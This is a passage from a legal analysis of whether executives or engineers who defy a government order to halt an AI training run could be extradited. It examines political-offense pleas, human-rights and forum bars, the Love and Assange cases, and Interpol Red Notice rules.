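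Pleas that an offense is political rarely succeed. According to a guide from the Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police, the grounds for refusing extradition over political and military offenses have very little practical importance today. But people still raise such pleas, and in Switzerland a court decides them even if the ministry has already approved extradition. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court ruled on one in December 2025, in a case about extradition to Germany, and on another in April 2026, in a case about Slovenia.

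### The developer's argument

The executive or the engineer could argue as follows:

1. A halt order is an act of national policy.
2. Someone who defies it opposes that policy.
3. A crime that consists of opposing national policy is political.

If all three premises are true, B should refuse extradition.

The first is true of almost any halt order, but also of export controls and sanctions, and courts do not usually treat breaches of those as political offenses. Omnilex's *Mutual legal assistance disclosure of bank files and third party secrecy* reports that in 1987 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered an American request for evidence about an illegal export of helicopters to North Korea and held that the offense was neither political nor fiscal. Bulgaria extradited Sahib Abd Amir Haddad to Germany, where a court convicted him over machines that could bore cannon barrels for Iraq, according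 to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Sentences American in Arms-Related Deal With Iraq*.

In May 2019, a Frankfurt court also found no legal obstacle to extraditing Khalili, an Iranian, to the United States in a sanctions case. But it ordered his release in February 2020 because more than two years in detention had become disproportionate, according to German Practice in International Law's *Germany releases Iranian in prisoner swap rather than extraditing him* (2021). He flew home with Iran's foreign minister as part of a prisoner swap.

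The second premise is wrong because people can break a rule without opposing it. Someone who evades taxes may have no objection to taxation, and an executive who secretly continues a training run may be glad that his competitors have stopped.

The third premise is the weakest. Many people oppose a government's policies without trying to replace it, and both the incidence test and the Swiss test require something closer to a fight over who governs. How far the argument fails depends on the developer's reasons and on which country hears the case.

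Suppose first that the executive continues the run because he wants to sell the model. He has no political purpose, so he cannot claim a relative political offense under any of these tests. He could invoke the exception only if A made Germany's mistake and charged him with treason.

The engineer has a better case if she acts in protest. Suppose she believes that A's government ordered the halt to keep powerful AI for itself, publishes her reasons and promises to release the finished model to everyone. Her crime is closely connected to her cause, because completing the run directly defeats the policy she objects to. She would still lose under the incidence test, because there is no uprising. She would probably lose in Switzerland too, because a dispute over technology policy is not a struggle for power. The Swiss result could change if A's president had halted every AI project except one run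 by his own security service and was using that project's model against the opposition. Even then, A would argue that the danger of the run was out of proportion to her aim.

Austria would be her best choice. She has used no violence, and the Austrian statute lists only consequences that have occurred or that the person intended. She has not caused a catastrophe and does not want one. The list is not exhaustive, so A could still ask the judge to consider the risk of one, but it would be relying on a prediction that experts might dispute.

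If she is working for a rival government, the exception poses a greater risk to A's request. Prosecutors will be tempted to charge espionage, which is a pure political offense. American law offers an alternative: it punishes ordinary theft of trade secrets by up to 10 years in prison and theft to benefit a foreign government by up to 15. Charging ordinary theft would lower the maximum sentence but make the case look much less political. Prosecutors would also not have to prove whom she meant to benefit, the point on which the American request to extradite Takashi Okamoto failed in Tokyo.

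A rival government that employs the engineer could also try to get her back by filing its own extradition request, provided it could accuse her of a plausible crime. Brazil rejected a US request for Sergei Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer whom the United States accused of espionage. The Insider's *Brazil rejects US extradition request for Russian military intelligence officer* reports that Russia had asked for him first and that Brazil's Supreme Court had approved its request. If the rival government is B itself, the case is unlikely to reach a judge.

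### Requests made to punish political opinions

Article 3(2) of the 1957 European Convention on Extradition also requires a state to refuse a request, even for an ordinary crime, if it has substantial grounds for believing that the real purpose is to punish the person for race, religion, nationality or political opinion. The same applies if one of these could prejudice the person's position after surrender. The executive could therefore invoke this clause against a fraud charge with no political element.

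In Britain, the bar on requests made to punish political opinions matters more than the political-offense exception, because the Extradition Act 2003 contains only the bar. Britain's extradition treaty with the United States does contain the exception, and this mismatch was at issue in the litigation over Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. In the United States, judges apply the exception but normally leave it to the Secretary of State to assess the requesting government's motives.

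Swiss practice suggests how much proof a developer would need. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police, there must be specific facts suggesting that the prosecution has a hidden motive. It is not enough to show that the case has received heavy press coverage or that the requesting government has made this type of crime a priority, or to allege a plot to remove someone from politics. The department's guide cites one successful example, Switzerland's refusal to help Russia investigate Yukos, an oil company whose former head had opposed President Putin.

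The claim would be harder to make against the United States. Under Swiss rulings collected by Omnilex, a legal database, the claim requires serious doubts about the independence of the requesting state's courts. The judges had no such doubts about American courts.

An executive's best evidence would probably be selective enforcement. If five companies ignored the halt and A prosecuted only the one whose chief executive had funded the opposition, a foreign judge might well be suspicious. The form of the order also matters. A statute with a published computing threshold applies to every company that crosses it, but a government that sends a private letter to one company, like the letter Anthropic received in June 2026, has to explain why it chose that company.

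### Marc Rich and economic offenses

Some states also refuse extradition for offenses against another government's tax or economic rules. The 1957 convention originally allowed extradition for tax and customs offenses only if the two states had agreed to it, but a 1978 protocol removed that restriction for states that joined the protocol. The convention also excludes purely military offenses, such as desertion. That exclusion would matter to AI developers only in unusual circumstances, such as if A had drafted its engineers into the army.

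Marc Rich, a commodities trader, left the United States for Switzerland in 1983, just before prosecutors indicted him. According to Swissinfo, he was accused of evading more than $48 million in taxes, committing fraud, circumventing oil price controls, and conspiring to buy more than six million barrels of Iranian oil despite an American embargo. Switzerland refused to extradite him, and he was still free when President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

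The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Swiss* attributes the refusal to Swiss law, under which tax evasion, unlike tax fraud, was not a felony. This dual-criminality argument does not explain the refusal on the oil charges. Article 3(3) of the Mutual Assistance Act, which came into force at the start of 1983, explains that refusal because it excludes currency, trade and economic offenses, and price controls and embargoes are economic measures.

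Israel, where Rich was a citizen, did not help either. In 1984 the United States sent it a Red Notice, an Interpol request to find and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol has its own test for whether such a case is political. Israel formally declined the request ten years later. Michael Ben-Yair, its attorney general at the time, said in the Los Angeles Times article *All the Fugitive's Men in Israel* that the charges were "fiscal and not fraud" and so fell outside the treaty. He added that no extradition request had followed the notice.

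Switzerland objected partly on foreign-policy grounds. *Swiss Perspective on Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1987) complains that the United States used trade regulation as a foreign-policy tool, which conflicted with Swiss neutrality. A halt order aimed at keeping AI away from A's rivals would invite the same complaint.

The exclusion has exceptions. Switzerland can provide evidence in cases of tax or customs fraud and can extradite people for aggravated forms of it. According to the Swiss ministry's guide, assistance is also possible if a treaty with the requesting state covers breaches of certain economic rules, such as breaking an embargo that Switzerland supports or unlawfully exporting advanced technology. An executive who took controlled weights to Zurich therefore could not count on being treated like Rich.

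The requesting state could reduce the risk of refusal by charging developers under a criminal statute that bans dangerous training runs rather than under export law. Such a statute looks more like the weapons-control law in Lerch's case, and Switzerland extradited him on charges under that law.

### Declaring the offense non-political

Governments have been narrowing the political-offense exception since at least 1856, when Belgium excluded attacks on foreign heads of state after an attempt on Napoleon III's life. The 1977 European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism listed crimes, including hijacking and hostage-taking, that its members would no longer treat as political, though it allowed reservations. Most American extradition treaties now exclude bombings and hostage-taking from the exception, as Arnold & Porter note.

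The United States and Britain made a similar change after American courts had refused to return several IRA members, one of whom had bombed a British army barracks. A supplementary treaty signed in 1985 removed most violent crimes from the exception. In return, the US Senate insisted on a clause that let American judges refuse a request made to punish someone's political opinions.

EU countries dropped the exception among themselves when they adopted the European arrest warrant. The German judges in Carles Puigdemont's case therefore compared German and Spanish laws on rebellion and did not ask whether rebellion was political.

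A state can also change its own law. The Swiss Mutual Assistance Act rules out the political plea for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and for especially reprehensible acts that endanger lives for extortion or duress, for instance by causing a catastrophe. A reckless training run would not qualify, because the developers are not trying to extort anything. A closer model is Article 7 of Switzerland's *Embargo Act* (2002), under which violations of that act do not count as currency, trade or economic-policy offenses. A similar one-sentence provision could settle the same question for halt orders.

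States could agree that continuing to train an AI system after a lawful order to stop is not a political offense. They would not have to amend each extradition treaty separately. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-32* explains that some multilateral conventions make the crimes they cover extraditable under every existing extradition treaty between their members. An AI convention could do this for halt-order offenses and also declare them non-political.

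Such a clause would defeat the argument that defying a halt order is a pure political offense, and the engineer could no longer rely on her protest, even in Austria. It would not cover a treason or espionage charge based on the same facts. It would also leave in place the bar on requests made to punish political opinions, as the antiterrorism conventions did. National constitutions could also limit its effect. Brazil's constitution bars extraditing foreigners for political crimes, and a paper from the German Bundestag (2013) describes the refusal to extradite political offenders as part of Germany's constitutional right of asylum.

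B might also hesitate to sign. Almost every government already punishes hijacking, so agreeing to treat it as non-political is a small concession. A clause on halt orders would commit B in advance to treating A's decisions as non-political, even a decision to stop a project mainly because B's companies were benefiting from it. B would probably want to limit the clause to orders that meet a shared standard, such as an agreed computing threshold. The two governments would then have to agree on which training runs are too dangerous to allow, which is much harder than agreeing on how to extradite the people who carry them out.

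## Refusal on grounds of human rights, fairness and place of trial

Even if B's judges treat defying a halt order as an ordinary crime, the executive and the engineer can argue that surrender would violate their human rights, or that any trial should take place in B, where they did the work. Europe has especially extensive case law on these arguments. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including Britain, and people who lose in their national courts can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. British judges apply the convention themselves and must free anyone whose extradition would breach it.

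### Execution, prison and long sentences

The Strasbourg court first blocked an extradition on human-rights grounds in *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989). Virginia wanted Jens Soering, a young German, for the murder of his girlfriend's parents. The convention did not yet ban the death penalty, but the judges held that years on death row would be inhuman treatment, given his age and mental state. Britain surrendered him after the United States agreed not to prosecute him for capital murder.

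Under the test that developed from this case, the person must give substantial grounds for believing that they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The government must then dispel any doubts. The ban on such treatment is absolute, so A could not reply that the training run had endangered millions of people.

A halt offense with a 20-year maximum does not expose the engineer to the death penalty, but giving the model to a foreign government could, because American law allows execution for some forms of espionage. Britain's home secretary may not extradite anyone who could be sentenced to death unless the requesting country gives a written assurance that it will not impose the sentence or will not carry it out.

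Life imprisonment without parole can also be inhuman. In *Sanchez-Sanchez v. the United Kingdom* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights set a two-stage test for extradition cases. The person must first show a real risk of receiving such a sentence. If he does, the court asks whether the requesting country has a process, available from the day of sentencing, for reviewing his progress toward rehabilitation or other grounds for release.

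American prosecutors accused Sanchez-Sanchez of jointly running a Mexican drug-trafficking organization, on four charges that each carried up to life in prison (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He lost at the first stage because he could not show that American judges had imposed life without parole on comparable defendants. Impunity Watch's *ECHR Continues Disappointing Extradition Trend* criticizes the court for reading the ban on inhuman treatment so narrowly and for overruling its more generous decision in *Trabelsi v. Belgium* (2014).

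The executive could point out that American judges can make sentences run one after another, so that five counts might mean 100 years, and that the federal system has abolished parole. But he would need evidence that judges impose consecutive sentences on people like him, and no one is known to have been sentenced for defying an AI halt order. He could also argue that 20 years is grossly disproportionate. The Strasbourg court accepts that argument only in rare cases, and it would sound weak in Britain if Parliament had created a similar offense with a similar sentence.

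Prison conditions are also a weak objection to extraditing a healthy person to the United States. In *Babar Ahmad and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights let Britain extradite terrorism suspects who might have spent years in near-isolation at ADX Florence, the most restrictive federal prison. A convicted AI executive would probably go to a much less restrictive one.

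### Unfair trials and retroactive laws

A person can block extradition over an unfair trial abroad only by showing a real risk of a "flagrant denial" of justice, which British judges take to mean that the foreign country would completely destroy the right to a fair trial. In the High Court's *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024), lawyers for the WikiLeaks founder argued that the threat of huge sentences pushes more than 97% of American defendants to plead guilty, that his jurors would live near the headquarters of the CIA, and that senior politicians had denounced him. The judges found that none of this came close to a flagrant denial of justice. American courts question jurors carefully, and one county in the jury area had 1.1 million people to choose from.

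The judges also accepted an American sentencing practice that weakens the rule of speciality. In *United States v. Garcia* (2000), a man extradited on cannabis and firearm charges pleaded guilty, and the sentencing judge took into account a murder for which he had not been extradited. An appeals court upheld the sentence because, under American law, it still punished only the crimes in the indictment. So if Britain surrendered the executive for stealing hard drives but not for defying the halt order, an American judge might still lengthen his sentence for theft because of the training run, up to the maximum for theft.

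The engineer's objection would be much stronger if A planned to try her in an emergency court. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), Poland had let the CIA fly a terrorism suspect out of the country even though he faced trial by military commission at Guantánamo Bay. The Strasbourg court found a real risk of a flagrantly unfair trial, partly because the commission was not independent and might well admit evidence obtained by torture. If A created a tribunal of security officials to try people who defied its halt orders, a European court would probably refuse to send anyone there.

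Secret evidence is a more likely problem, since A may have classified reasons for the halt. In American criminal trials, a judge can replace classified documents with summaries if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to defend herself. A European judge would probably accept such summaries, but not a conviction based mainly on evidence that neither the engineer nor her lawyer could challenge. A could avoid much of the problem by defining the offense so that prosecutors must prove the order and her defiance, but not the danger that led to the order.

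The convention also forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. If A passed its halt statute in May and charged the engineer over a run she finished in April, she would have a very strong objection. An argument that the law was too vague would be harder to make. Assange said he could not have foreseen that the United States would prosecute a publisher of leaked documents. The High Court replied that American courts can strike down vague criminal laws and could consider his complaint at trial. An executive who claimed he could not tell whether a letter like Lutnick's covered his project would probably get the same answer.

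### Lauri Love

The High Court's *Love v USA* (2018) is the closest British case to that of an engineer who works from home. Lauri Love, a British and Finnish citizen, lived with his parents in England. American prosecutors alleged that in 2012 and 2013 he and others broke into the networks of the Federal Reserve, the US Army, NASA and other agencies and companies. The group allegedly left backdoors so that they could return, and copied employees' personal details. An FBI informant had access to the chat room where they discussed the attacks.

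In October 2013, after the FBI had asked for help, British police opened their own investigation and searched Love's family home. One of his computers was logged in to a chat room under a nickname the FBI had linked to the attacks, and some of the machines held stolen data. Police arrested him, but in 2014 British prosecutors decided to let the American case go first. Grand juries in New Jersey, New York and Virginia indicted him. A district judge approved his extradition in 2016, and he appealed, arguing that he should stand trial in Britain and that extradition would endanger his life.

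His first argument relied on the forum bar, a ground of refusal for cases in which much of the conduct took place in the United Kingdom and a trial there would be fairer. Parliament enacted it in 2013, after the home secretary had blocked the extradition of another hacker, Gary McKinnon. It applies only if the person performed a substantial part of the relevant activity in the United Kingdom. Love had, since he used his computers at home. The judge must then decide whether extradition would be against the interests of justice, considering only these matters:

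- where most of the harm occurred, or where the person intended it to occur
- the interests of the victims
- any belief of a British prosecutor that the United Kingdom is not the best place for the trial
- whether the evidence could be available in the United Kingdom
- any delay that would result from choosing one country over the other
- whether all the related prosecutions should take place in one country
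- the person's connections with the United Kingdom

Two of these matters strongly favored the United States. All the harm had occurred there, and more than 20 witnesses lived there. But the High Court thought the district judge had given too little weight to the points against an American trial. Most of the evidence was digital, and witnesses could testify by video. British prosecutors had not said that Britain was the wrong place for a trial, which counted slightly in Love's favor. His mental health might also collapse in American custody and leave him unfit for trial, in which case the victims would get no trial.

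Love's family ties were decisive. He had Asperger syndrome, severe depression and eczema so bad that he scratched until he bled, and his parents' daily care kept him stable. The judges said that his nationality, long residence, studies and girlfriend would not have been enough without his dependence on his parents.

His second argument was that his health would make extradition "oppressive", a separate ground of refusal with a high threshold. Two medical experts thought that he would probably try to kill himself. The district judge had relied on the evidence of a psychologist who once worked at a federal jail in New York, and who said that nobody commits suicide on suicide watch. The High Court saw that this did not solve the problem. Suicide watch would mean isolation, which would make his depression and eczema worse, and he could pretend to recover until the guards moved him off it. The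 same psychologist said that the New York jails had one psychologist for every 100 to 130 inmates with serious psychological problems. The judges gave this evidence more weight than the American government's descriptions of its policies. (In 2019, Jeffrey Epstein died in one of the two jails that they had considered, after staff had taken him off suicide watch.)

The judges blocked Love's extradition on both grounds but told Britain's prosecution service to "bend its endeavours to his prosecution". He is not known to have faced charges in Britain since.

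### When the forum bar would help a developer

*The Forum Bar* (Min, 2018) identifies Love's case as the first reported one in which the bar stopped an extradition. WilmerHale's *Lauri Love* predicted that the bar would rarely succeed. It succeeded again later in 2018 for Stuart Scott, a former HSBC currency trader whose alleged victim was a British company. It failed for Mike Lynch, a British software entrepreneur accused of inflating his company's accounts before its sale to Hewlett-Packard. Britain extradited him in 2023, and a San Francisco jury acquitted him the following year.

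Lynch's case is probably a better guide than Love's for a healthy executive. But if the two developers had directed their run from London, they would have an advantage over both men, because courts usually give heavy weight to where the harm occurred, and an unfinished training run may not have harmed anyone.

The forum bar would be hard for the developers to use, because it exists for offenses that Britain can try fairly and effectively itself. British prosecutors might have nothing to charge them with, since no British minister had ordered them to stop. The same problem arises when a state refuses to surrender its own citizens. If refusal would mean no trial anywhere, a judge would have good reason to let the extradition proceed. The bar would be more useful against a charge of hacking or fraud, which an English court could try.

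British prosecutors can also defeat the forum bar by issuing a certificate. It must state either that they considered the matching British offenses and decided not to prosecute, because the evidence was insufficient or prosecution was not in the public interest, or that a British trial raises concerns about disclosing sensitive material. Material can be sensitive for reasons of national security or international relations, and a file on an advanced AI model could easily qualify. The developers could challenge the certificate only on appeal and on narrow grounds.

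### Julian Assange

American prosecutors accused Assange of helping Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, to obtain hundreds of thousands of secret documents, and of publishing some that named informants. He faced 17 charges under the Espionage Act, each carrying up to ten years in prison, and one hacking charge carrying up to five. In January 2021, a district judge in London rejected all his objections except that extradition would be oppressive because of his mental health, particularly since the United States might impose "special administrative measures", which severely limit a prisoner's contact with other people.

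The United States then promised not to impose those measures and to let him serve any sentence in Australia, his home country. In December 2021, the High Court accepted these promises and reversed the ruling. The home secretary ordered his extradition the following June, and he tried to appeal on nine grounds.

Julian Assange argued that the extradition treaty between Britain and the United States protected him because it contains an exception for political offenses. The High Court ruled in March 2024 that he could not rely on the exception, because a treaty gives individuals no rights in British courts unless Parliament writes it into law, and Parliament had left this exception out of the Extradition Act 2003. The home secretary could not apply it either, since the act requires her to order extradition once its own conditions are met. An engineer who defied a halt order in protest therefore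 could not invoke the exception in London, however political her offense was.

The 2003 act does bar requests made to punish political opinions, but Assange failed on this point too. The judges were willing to assume he had acted out of political conviction, but he had to show that the American government's purpose was probably political. A federal prosecutor, Gordon Kromberg, had sworn that the charges rested on the evidence, and Assange's lawyers did not accuse him of dishonesty.

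Kromberg's evidence also gave Assange his best argument. He had written that prosecutors might argue at trial that the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, does not protect foreigners, at least for national defense information. The 2003 act forbids extradition if a person might be prejudiced at trial because of nationality. Free speech was central to Assange's defense, so the judges thought he might have a case on both nationality and freedom of expression. They were also concerned about the death penalty, because the home secretary's lawyer had conceded that nothing prevented prosecutors from adding a capital charge based on the same facts.

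The judges gave the United States three weeks to offer assurances on these points. At the next hearing, in May, Assange's lawyers accepted the promise about the death penalty but disputed the one about free speech. Goodwin, a journalist at *Computer Weekly*, reports that the court then gave Assange permission to appeal.

The appeal never took place because Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024 to one conspiracy charge before an American court in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific. The judge sentenced him to the roughly five years he had already spent in a London prison, and he flew home to Australia. The High Court never decided whether the district judge had been wrong to reject his arguments about nationality and free expression.

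### Publishing weights or research

A developer might defend publishing research or model weights as free expression, but would find it hard to defend the training run itself that way. In Assange's case, the High Court treated his alleged encouragement of theft and hacking as ordinary crime, even if he did it for journalism. Renting computers and restarting a training job are even further from expression.

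A research paper has the best claim to protection because it exists to communicate ideas. European and American law still allow some restrictions for national security, and a paper that told readers how to evade a halt would be easier to restrict than one that criticized the halt.

Courts have not settled whether publishing a model's weights is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may still regulate it for what it does. Weights are a harder case because they are mainly useful for running the model, whereas people can read source code.

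The reasoning on publication in Assange's case would probably count against releasing weights. Prosecutors had limited the publication charges to documents that named informants. The judges saw no public interest in revealing the names and noted that newspapers that had worked with Assange condemned the unredacted release. If the engineer wanted to prove that A had halted every project except its own, internal memos could show this without giving everyone a working copy of the model. She might reply that outsiders need the weights to check whether the model is dangerous, but A could answer that she should have given them to a few independent testers instead.

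Her nationality might help her more than these arguments. She would have to show a flagrant denial of free expression to block extradition on that ground, and British judges expect American courts to consider free speech properly. But if she published the weights from London, American prosecutors could argue that a foreigner who acts abroad has no First Amendment rights. She could then argue that her nationality would prejudice her at trial, an argument Assange never got to test on appeal. The executive could not make this argument because he is an American citizen.

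### What assurances can fix

A requesting state can answer many objections with an assurance, a formal promise about how it will treat the person. In *Othman v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights said judges should consider, among other things, how specific the promise is, whether the official who gives it can bind the state, and whether anyone can check that the state keeps it.

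Assurances work best when the government controls what it promises. Prosecutors decide whether to seek the death penalty, so their promise not to seek it rules it out. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Harkins and Edwards v. the United Kingdom* (2012), two men faced murder charges in the United States, and American authorities gave such assurances for both, according to a factsheet from the court. For a halt offense, A could also promise a trial in an ordinary court, proper medical care, and a transfer to B to serve the sentence.

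But a government cannot promise how its judges will rule. According to Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the United States gave an assurance that Assange could "raise and seek to rely upon" the First Amendment at trial. His lawyers objected that being allowed to raise a defense did not entitle him to it. *Julian Assange's appeal to avoid extradition will go ahead*, published in The Conversation, reports that the United States accepted that the trial court could reject whatever position prosecutors took. A would have the same difficulty if the engineer argued that its courts might deny her free-speech rights because she is a foreigner.

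A requesting state can offer an assurance even after a court has ruled against it. In Assange's case, British judges reasoned that if they rejected an assurance for being late, the United States could make a new request that included it. A developer who defeats a request on grounds of health or prison conditions may therefore still face extradition if A later offers better assurances. Love's objection would have been harder to answer with an assurance, because the protection he needed was living with his parents.

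### Asylum

Britain generally cannot extradite someone whose asylum claim is undecided. If the claim succeeds, the home secretary can refuse to send the extradition request to a judge. In the EU, refugee status granted by one member state can also protect a person from extradition by another. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that Germany could not extradite a Turkish citizen to Turkey while Italy still recognized him as a refugee.

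Asylum would protect neither the executive nor the engineer from A. A refugee is someone outside their own country who fears persecution there for reasons such as political opinion. The engineer is a citizen of B, so she does not need asylum there, and officials in any third country could tell her to return to B. The executive may fear A's government, but the Refugee Convention requires a person with two nationalities to have good reason to fear persecution in both countries.

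A colleague with only A's passport could apply for refugee status. He would have to show that A was persecuting him, not just prosecuting him for breaking a law that applied to everyone. The convention also excludes people who committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived. If he had continued the run in A for a weekend before leaving, officials might disagree about whether that was a serious crime, though a 20-year maximum sentence would count against him. Even without refugee status, all three would still have absolute protection against being sent to face torture or inhuman treatment.

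### Trust in American justice

How well these objections work against an American request depends partly on how far foreign judges trust the American government. In Love's case, the judges examined the official account of prison care and did not believe that the care would protect him. In 2021, judges trusted the government's promises about Assange. The UK Supreme Court freed Joseph El-Khouri in 2025 because of where he had acted, not because of how American courts would treat him, so that decision is not a sign of falling trust.

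In July 2025, Canada's Federal Court temporarily stopped the deportation of Angel Jenkel, a nonbinary American, because an immigration officer had not properly considered current conditions for LGBT people in the United States. The ruling shows some judicial concern about recent changes there, but Jenkel was not wanted for a crime, and a temporary stay of deportation requires less proof than a refusal to extradite.

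The motives of American prosecutors may also have become easier to question. Kromberg, whose word carried so much weight in Assange's case, worked in the Eastern District of Virginia. In September 2025, a newly installed prosecutor in that district obtained an indictment against James Comey, a former FBI director and critic of President Trump, after Trump had publicly called for his prosecution. A judge dismissed the indictment in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. An AI executive who had publicly opposed the president would cite this episode, but he would still need evidence that his own prosecution was politically motivated.

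## Interpol Red Notices and the neutrality rule

Before A can ask for anyone's extradition, it has to know which country they are in. If A has lost track of the executive and the engineer, or expects them to travel, it can ask Interpol to alert police elsewhere. Interpol connects the police forces of 196 countries but cannot arrest anyone itself.

Interpol's *Red Notices* defines a Red Notice as a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a person pending extradition or similar legal action. The notice is based on a warrant from the requesting country and is not itself an international arrest warrant, though people often call it one. Each member country decides what legal force to give the notice, and Interpol cannot compel an arrest.

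In a fact sheet, Interpol (2025) notes that many members consider a Red Notice a valid request for provisional arrest, so airport police in those countries could detain the executive on the notice alone. American police could not, according to Red Notice Monitor, a blog about abuse of the system. Since the Extradition (Provisional Arrest) Act 2020, British police can arrest someone without a British warrant at the request of certain trusted countries, including the United States, once the National Crime Agency has certified the request. But the offense must be punishable by at least three years in prison under British law, so police could not use this power against a developer wanted only for defying a halt order.

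A could also send a diffusion, a request that a country circulates itself to some or all other members (Interpol's *About Notices*). Interpol's *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2024) require members to use a diffusion if they want to limit who sees the request, or if it does not qualify for a notice. A might prefer a diffusion because it could alert twenty friendly governments without telling B and avoid some conditions that apply only to Red Notices. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis explains that Interpol's staff also review wanted-person diffusions, though an article on the legal news site Mondaq suggests that these may receive less scrutiny.

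### From warrant to publication

The process starts with an arrest warrant in A. A's National Central Bureau, the office that links its police to Interpol, then sends a request that identifies the person and gives the charge, the law, the maximum sentence and a short summary of the facts. The bureau must also ensure that A's authorities will seek extradition if another country arrests the person. A cannot hide a Red Notice from particular members, so B's police could read the summary even if A had issued the halt order in secret.

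A task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists checks whether each Red Notice request meets Interpol's rules, but it does not weigh the evidence or decide guilt. Red Notice Monitor reports that the task force has 45 staff for more than 10,000 Red Notices a year. During the review, the request already appears in an Interpol database, marked as unpublished. If the task force approves it, Interpol informs every member's bureau on the day of publication. The public can see only a minority of notices, and most people find out about theirs at a border.

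When police find the executive, they must tell A immediately, as far as their own law allows, and A must promptly send the extradition papers. If A learns where he is but takes no action and cannot give a good reason, Interpol must cancel the notice, so A cannot keep a notice in place merely to make his life difficult.

The executive can challenge the notice before the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body that charges no fee. Once his application is admissible, the commission is supposed to decide within four months whether to give him access to his data and within nine months whether to delete it. JD Supra's *Lyon, France* describes delays beyond these limits in 2024.

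### Article 3 and the predominance test

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". The rule protects both individuals from persecution and Interpol itself, whose members include governments on both sides of most international disputes.

Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024) explains how the staff apply it. Like national courts, they treat treason and espionage as pure political offenses and refuse to help. For offenses that also contain an ordinary crime, they use a predominance test, much as Swiss judges do, and consider seven factors:

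- the charges and the underlying facts
- the status of the person
- which country or body made the request
- the views of other members or international bodies
- obligations under international law
- the effect on Interpol's neutrality
- the general context

Other members' views could be a particular problem for A. In one of the repository's hypothetical examples, a country seeks a foreigner for corruption and his home country protests that the case is political. Interpol may refuse the notice as a result. If B told Interpol that A had ordered the halt to protect its own lead in AI, B could weaken the request before any court considered it.

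The nearest precedents for halt orders are cases about sanctions and export controls. Interpol generally cooperates if the UN Security Council imposed the sanctions or if they reflect an international consensus. It is also fairly willing to help with unlicensed exports of weapons and dual-use goods, because many governments have agreed to control them. A request based on a measure that one country adopted alone for foreign-policy reasons is more likely to breach Article 3. A halt order from A alone would have little international support unless other governments had restricted similar training runs. A treaty like the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed would help A's case, even if B had not joined it.

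Statements to the press by A's officials can also affect Interpol's decision. Interpol refused to process one diffusion after officials claimed that an illegal export of dual-use goods had been meant to benefit the importing state. It refused another after a press release described the exports as a threat to national security and to a regional balance of power. In a third case, officials stressed the need to keep sensitive technology from their country's adversaries but did not directly accuse the importing government of involvement, and Interpol allowed the diffusion.

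If A announces that two fugitives are helping B overtake it in AI, A may therefore lose Interpol's help. It would do better to describe them as people who broke a safety law for money, if that is true. But if A relied on the protective principle in court to claim jurisdiction over the engineer, her lawyers could send A's national security arguments to Interpol.

### Whether defying a halt order is an administrative offense

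A Red Notice must also meet the conditions in Article 83 of the data-processing rules. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) report in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* that the General Assembly's only change to those rules in November 2025 was to delete an article on stolen works of art, so Article 83 stayed the same.

A Red Notice requires a "serious ordinary-law crime". If the person is awaiting trial, the offense must carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. If a court has sentenced him, he must have received at least six months or have at least six months left to serve. The two-year threshold is higher than the one-year minimum in most modern extradition treaties, so a halt statute with an 18-month maximum could support extradition but not, ordinarily, a Red Notice. The American export-control and emergency-powers acts easily meet the threshold, as would the Sanders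 bill, but the Defense Production Act does not.

Article 83 also excludes offenses originating in "a violation of laws or regulations of an administrative nature", unless the criminal activity aims to facilitate a serious crime or has a suspected connection to organized crime.

The executive could make a good argument that the exclusion covers defiance of a halt order. The word "originating" suggests that what matters is where the offense begins. If he had defied Lutnick's letter of June 2026, his offense would have begun with a government department's license requirement, even though the statute carries a prison sentence. He could add that he had injured nobody and taken nothing. Interpol gives traffic violations as an example of an excluded offense, and they too consist of breaking an official rule.

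A could reply that Interpol's examples (traffic violations, defamation and bad checks) are mostly minor, while A's own halt order was meant to prevent a catastrophe. It could also point to the repository, where Interpol classifies some unlicensed exports of dual-use goods as serious ordinary-law crimes. Those exports were crimes only because the exporter had no license. The comparison helps A but isn't conclusive, because Interpol was applying Article 3 rather than Article 83, most of the export cases concerned diffusions, and the goods had recognized military uses.

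The exclusion would probably cover defiance of a bare directive against an ordinary commercial model, but it is much less likely to cover violations of a statute that makes dangerous training itself a crime. The Sanders bill's pause, for example, would apply to anyone who trained a system above a fixed computing threshold, whether or not an official had ordered them to stop. Defiance of an individual order from the bill's new department would be harder to classify, because the offense would again depend on an agency's instruction.

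The exceptions would help A in only a few cases. If the executive was training a model to break into banks, A could say that he aimed to facilitate a serious crime. If he only wanted to sell the model, he would not have that aim just because a customer might misuse it.

A could also ask Interpol to waive the conditions on the type of offense and the length of the sentence, and surely would if it feared a global catastrophe. Article 83 allows a waiver if Interpol decides, after consulting the requesting country, that a notice would be particularly important to international police cooperation. But a waiver does not override Article 3, so A would still have to show that the case was not predominantly political.

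A fraud charge would make the request more conventional. Interpol lists fraud among the typical crimes behind Red Notices, and Baltic News' *INTERPOL report warns of increasingly sophisticated global financial fraud threat* reports that fraud-related notices and diffusions have increased by 54% since 2024. If a request includes several offenses, Interpol can publish a notice for all those that comply with its rules, if at least one meets Article 83's conditions. So if the executive had lied to rent computers, adding a fraud charge might allow Interpol to include the halt-order charge in the notice.

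However, Interpol looks at the facts as well as the name of the charge. If A wrote little about the lie in its summary and a great deal about national security, the task force might conclude that the fraud charge was a pretext. The executive could also argue that any complaint from the computer company about his lie was a private dispute, which Article 83 excludes too.

### Christopher Emms

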